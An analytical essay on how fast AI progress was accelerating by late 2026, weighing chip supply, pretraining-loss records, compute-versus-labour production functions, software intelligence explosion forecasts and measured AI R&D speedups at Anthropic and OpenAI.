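China has plenty of electricity, but a shortage of chips limits its AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of the country's largest, in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026 it used 170 megawatts and had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts that capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.2 million H100s. The Huawei chips at Horinger also need about 2.1 kilowatts of electricity for computing to match one H100. An H100 itself draws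 0.7 kilowatts, or nearly twice that with its share of the server.

Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough fast memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computation out of each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow to nine times by 2028. Together, these figures give Nvidia roughly 200 times as much total computation as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

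Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leading American ones, as DeepSeek's low-cost scores on ARC-AGI suggest. Dettmers cites Moonshot and Z.ai as proof that companies can come close to the frontier with few resources. This may be easier for them because others have already shown what works, so their example is better evidence that such companies can follow the leaders than that they can overtake them.

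### The falling cost of a fixed score

Dettmers's forecast runs until December 2027, so half of it can now be tested. Epoch AI reported in September 2026, in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall was much faster than the average.

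Estimates vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year, on a mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold a year. Its own estimate is five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms.

Chips that improve by 26% a year account for very little of a 13-fold fall in cost, so computing can get cheaper even if chips don't. This seriously weakens the prediction that AI will become unaffordable as GPUs stagnate. Dettmers doesn't share that prediction, and argues in his essay that smaller models and better software could soon make the largest data centres a burden to their owners.

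The figure is also weak evidence about new abilities. Once one company has trained a model that can answer a question, others can train a small model to imitate it, and the cost of reaching a given score falls. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the performance of frontier models within a year. If the best models had stopped improving in 2025, prices for existing abilities could still have fallen steeply in 2026.

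### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A better test is whether the best models kept improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning and other refinements. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training.

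*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (Overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

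Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws predict instead that each year's fall should be smaller than the last if compute grows by the same factor every year, because the reducible loss then shrinks by the same percentage each year. At the new rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 would be followed within five months by one with a loss of 0.70.

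This result counts against Dettmers's forecast. He had called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and predicted only one or two more years of scaling, but the first of those years brought the steepest fall on record. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the data as rare confirmation from inside a company that pretraining still works. In 2026 AI systems also settled questions that no person had answered, including the Unique Games Conjecture, whereas Dettmers had expected them only to fill gaps.

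The sevenfold figure is less informative than it seems because the earlier period was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. Over the four years from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. The data could therefore reflect a long delay followed by rapid catching up.

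gw (2026) proposes this explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model that appeared around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. By then the company also had far more chips than its base models had used, so it could fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and scale up several times in quick succession.

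A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 16-fold over 2024 and 2025, while the loss barely moved. Suppose no model could get below 0.5 on this text and the rest of the loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, as in the scaling laws. Applying 16 times the compute to GPT-4's loss gives

0.5 + (0.91 − 0.5) / 16^0.15 = 0.77

which is almost exactly what OpenAI reached, with no new ideas at all. The answer depends on the floor, which nobody knows. A floor of 0.3 gives 0.70 and a floor of 0.6 gives 0.80. OpenAI may also have spent a different share of its compute on pretraining. Still, more chips could plausibly explain most of the fall, and if so, it should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Fu's claim that models lag behind hardware fits this history well.

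There are doubts about the measurements too. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the published figures don't correct for this, they hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the change of pace. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic's models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also shows loss falling, which gives OpenAI's measurements some support.

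### What each measure can separate

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anyone who judged progress by loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made no progress for most of 2023 to 2025, when its models were learning to reason.

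A very capable model can also have a terrible loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite.

Scores on difficult tests show more directly whether the best models can do something new. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincided with reasoning models, which brought longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the index which of them caused it. Epoch AI checked four measures and found an acceleration in all but one, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

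| Measure | What can improve it | Does it show new ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed score | better software, cheaper chips, lower profit margins, small models that imitate large ones | no |
| Pretraining loss of the best model | better software, better data, more compute | only in prediction |
| Best score on hard tests | all of these except lower costs, plus reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | yes, on the tasks tested |

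None of these records distinguishes better software from more compute. OpenAI's graph plots loss against date, so a model that used ten times the compute of its predecessor looks the same as one trained by a much better method. If researchers knew how much compute each run used, they could compare models trained with the same amount, and any remaining fall in loss would have to come from better methods or data. Companies have a commercial reason to keep those figures private, since competitors could use them to work out how efficient a company's methods are.

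## Whether research effort can replace computing power

Even complete records of that kind would cover only years in which people did most of the research. A software intelligence explosion would begin later, once AI systems can do the research themselves. A company could then have millions of AI researchers but no more chips than before to test their ideas. How much faster AI would improve depends on how far extra research effort can make up for a shortage of experiments.

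### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output in terms of inputs. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson uses the standard version with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the speed of software progress, with today's speed equal to 1.
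- K is the compute available for experiments, also 1 today.
- L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI, also 1 today.
- α is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Starting from today's values, 1% more compute raises Y by about α%.
- ρ (rho) is a number no greater than 1 that describes how well one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about 0.5% more compute per researcher.

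Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 1/2) and ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 2², or 4. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. There is no ceiling when ρ is zero or positive. The table shows the speed of progress with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
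|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

This ceiling limits how fast AI improves, whereas the one in Naam's model limited how capable it could become. The ceiling on speed depends heavily on the weights. With ρ = −0.2, it is 412 if α is 0.3, 32 if α is 0.5 and 6 if α is 0.7.

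### The case for a bottleneck

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to find out whether it helps, and testing takes chips. AI systems could design better tests and write the code faster, but once every experiment is as informative as it can be, more researchers add nothing. Good ideas also get harder to find. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last, progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow down.

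Experiments take time as well. Suppose that one round of research consists of 30 days of thinking and programming followed by 60 days of training. Researchers who could do the thinking and programming instantly would cut the round from 90 days to 60, making progress only 1.5 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they would also have to learn what they need from nine days of training instead of 60.

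Shorter or smaller experiments may miss the most important improvements. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain why training had become an estimated 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 through better algorithms. In small models, the innovations they tested together made training less than ten times as efficient. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

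Small tests can mislead researchers about a method's value at larger scales. Suppose a new method is worth 5% extra compute in a small test, and its advantage doubles with every thousandfold increase in scale. Researchers could easily mistake the 5% for noise, even though the method would be worth 40% extra compute in a run a billion times larger. However, Gundlach and colleagues discovered the transformer's growing advantage with models far smaller than commercial ones, by training each design at several sizes and comparing the trends. AI researchers could do the same, provided the trends continue at larger scales.

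Evidence from other industries also suggests a bottleneck. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in US manufacturing was about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Researchers at Epoch AI cited this figure and argued that, if AI research is similar, a software intelligence explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100.

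### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion might increase it a millionfold. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not workers who think faster or have better ideas. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the typical one.

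Companies can also reorganise their work. The economist Charles Jones suggested that labour and equipment replace each other poorly at first, but better once firms have invented methods that suit the new mix. Inventing these methods normally takes years, but Davidson thinks AI systems that think very fast might do it in days or weeks.

If better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same amount of compute. This might not help if only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, because those models keep growing. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Researchers could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, but algorithms kept improving.

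This is a good argument against the view that only the largest experiments matter. But compute for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same ten years, and if hardware were fixed, that compute could grow only through better software.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings themselves implausible. An unlimited number of superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to these options. Davidson can't believe that they would make progress less than ten times as fast, and doubts that the ceiling is below 30 times. That suggests a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Davidson derives this range from a guess about the ceiling, so the formula adds no evidence, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can guess a lower ceiling.

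The production function may also be the wrong kind of model. When ρ is negative, the scarcest input limits how much the others can contribute. But AI can improve by several routes, including better training data and better tools around an existing model. Some of these need few large experiments, so researchers will turn to them if a shortage of computing power blocks the others.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on fixed hardware. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more chips, so doubling software efficiency doubles it. Davidson concludes that limited compute probably won't stop such an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. It may slow the early stages more than this suggests, since with a thousand times the labour, progress is three times slower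 at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0.

### New researchers against harder ideas

Even without a ceiling, progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared the two in 2025 using r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. Software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

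If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much effort as the last, but there are also twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the effort, and twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort and twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

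Davidson and Thomas Houlden used this model for a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They began with Epoch AI's data on image recognition, then adjusted r for the differences between that record and a software intelligence explosion.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition programs, per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
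| Better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first figure and the ratio behind the fifth come from data, but the other steps rely heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden spread their uncertainty about r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the probability that r exceeds 1 at 58%. Lowering the whole range by a quarter would reduce that to 45%. Acceleration would also be gradual at their central estimate of r = 1.2. Each doubling would take about 3% less time than the last, after allowing for researchers duplicating one another's work.

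Most of the speed in their forecast comes from the initial jump. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If compute stays fixed, they see about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They assume that software has supplied only half of recent progress, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at the old pace.

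The forecast assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, although some of the surveys used to estimate the initial jump asked researchers to take compute into account. If ρ were −0.5, no amount of labour could make progress eight times as fast. If ρ were −0.2, 900 times the labour would make it about ten times as fast, ignoring duplicated work. So the forecast mostly describes what would happen if compute did not tightly limit how fast progress could become. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

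### How short a research cycle can get

In models like these, software can become infinitely good by a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen, but the mathematics influences how people imagine an intelligence explosion. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the infinity comes from treating improvement as continuous. AI systems actually improve in rounds, and each successor takes time to design, train and test. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

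If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. It can still grow faster than exponentially, for instance by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after.

Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which computers double in speed after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, giving infinitely many doublings within four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

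Training runs are one likely source of a minimum time per round. Suppose that each round doubles a system's capability, and that the first takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI halves the research time in every round but can't shorten the training, the rounds last 12, 7.5, 5.3 and 4.1 months, and approach three. Capability then doubles about every three months, a 16-fold rise each year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Naam's model couldn't show this effect because every generation in it took the same time.

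Ord thinks a likely path is exponential growth at human speed, then faster-than-exponential growth as AI shortens each round of development, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. More chips could shorten a training run up to a point, and so could more efficient software. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

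Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may improve or worsen later. Many of these models describe growth in efficiency, not intelligence. Even unlimited efficiency might not make a system good at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically. But progress could be dangerous without exploding, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of change every year.

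### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

The first estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). In their model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, and F combines research compute and labour using the production function above. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate effort. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms also increase research labour. The table gives the condition for explosive growth and applies it to Davidson and Houlden's median values, which are φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights.

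| Elasticity, σ | Condition for explosive growth | With the median values |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75, so no explosion |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α) × λ > 1 | 1.05, so just enough |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35, so an explosion |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own. Their condition leaves out Davidson's point that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need.

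They estimated the elasticity from what companies bought. If a company chooses its staff and research compute to keep costs down, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is now the company's research compute, H is its number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute (not the r in Eth and Davidson's model). A high σ means that companies greatly increase compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to labour. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all, each for one company in one year.

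The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means they are very good substitutes. The second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments the size of the largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

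A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth. The company increases both the size of its largest training run and its research compute 1,000-fold, and its staff 2.6-fold. Research compute per employee rises about 380-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs 100 times as much, and the company can run only as many of these experiments as before. The number of experiments per employee falls to 38% of its old level after a hundredfold rise in their relative price, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

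The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may have changed. Assuming a fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

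The first estimate also depended on the method. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but this change moves the elasticity below 1, which implies a ceiling. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 325, so it would take a long time to matter. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The second estimate stayed close to or below zero in every check.

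The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the listed price. During a chip shortage, their purchases may reflect what was available more than what they wanted. The data describe human employees, so they can't show what faster or more intelligent researchers would achieve with the same chips.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

By late 2026, there was evidence on this question from companies whose researchers used AI heavily. A year earlier, few forecasters had expected a large effect soon. In the pilot survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

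The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

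The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of capabilities. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Progress was already fast in the earlier period, which included the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

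METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but noted that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

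Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share was less than half. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli counts the effect of that compute separately. The calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

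labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose research compute had grown to twice what the earlier trend would have provided. That alone would make progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Labour would then need to speed progress up by a further factor of only 1.39 to reach METR's 1.9, so each input would account for about half of the acceleration.

AI may still have made the extra compute worth buying. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware, so the extra compute can't count as AI's contribution when we assess whether one could happen.

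The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to meet the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" the company must observe or expect progress at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs. On 6 November Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, the company had written in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

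In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from METR's report that there are no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns to stop progress accelerating further. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The absence of a visible bottleneck is weak evidence at this stage that there is no ceiling, because with a modest increase in labour, the production function gives almost the same speed with or without one.

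### What OpenAI's agents do and cost

The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The November instalment reported a median of $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

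The agents were also becoming more reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks they completed without human help.

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so these rates don't show what share of all research the agents could do. In September, OpenAI said that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

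The spending figures measure the use of AI labour, which itself requires compute. They don't show whether researchers needed fewer experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown significantly. OpenAI called compute "another gating factor for progress" that might become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

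On 7 August that summer, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving other work onto the chips. So they had a backlog of experiments worth running. The figures don't show how valuable the replacement experiments were, or how much the restrictions slowed progress.

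Even perfect measurements of this period might not reveal the elasticity. If an agent's working day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's researchers and agents together would supply about four times the labour of the researchers alone. With fixed compute and equal weights, that would make progress 1.6 times as fast at ρ = −1, 2.0 times at ρ = 0 and 2.3 times at ρ = 0.5. All three figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, although at ρ = −1 adding labour could never more than double the speed of progress, while the other two values set no such limit.

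The 2026 evidence therefore shows that research labour became much cheaper and that companies used far more of it. But companies were adding compute at the same time, so the evidence doesn't show that compute became less of a constraint. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss has the same problem.

### An experiment that would tell

A company could test this by randomly assigning comparable research teams their normal compute for experiments, a tenth of it or a hundredth of it, while keeping their staff and agent budgets the same. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. Testing a team with a hundredth of the compute should therefore provide the same information as testing a company with a hundred times the labour, and would cost far less. With equal weights, these teams would progress at the following fractions of the normal speed.

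| ρ | A tenth of the compute | A hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 2% |
| −0.5 | 23% | 3% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 6% |
| 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 30% |

Using two reduced levels of compute would also help to estimate ρ separately from the weights. If ρ is 0, each tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor, whatever the weights are. The second cut slows progress by a larger factor than the first if ρ is negative, and by a smaller factor if ρ is positive.

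The closest thing to such data so far is a set of interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would progress at 60% of their normal speed, which is higher than any figure in the table. If that guess is right, compute has less weight than labour. With ρ = 0, for example, its weight would be 0.22, about half the exponent in Greenblatt's formula. But people may misjudge how they would work under conditions they have never tried.

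The teams would need several months to adapt, since Jones's argument implies that a shortage hurts most at first. The company would also have to test each team's best method in a large training run. If methods developed with little compute still worked at that scale, small experiments could replace many large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be the better guide. Their second estimate would be the better guide if the methods failed.
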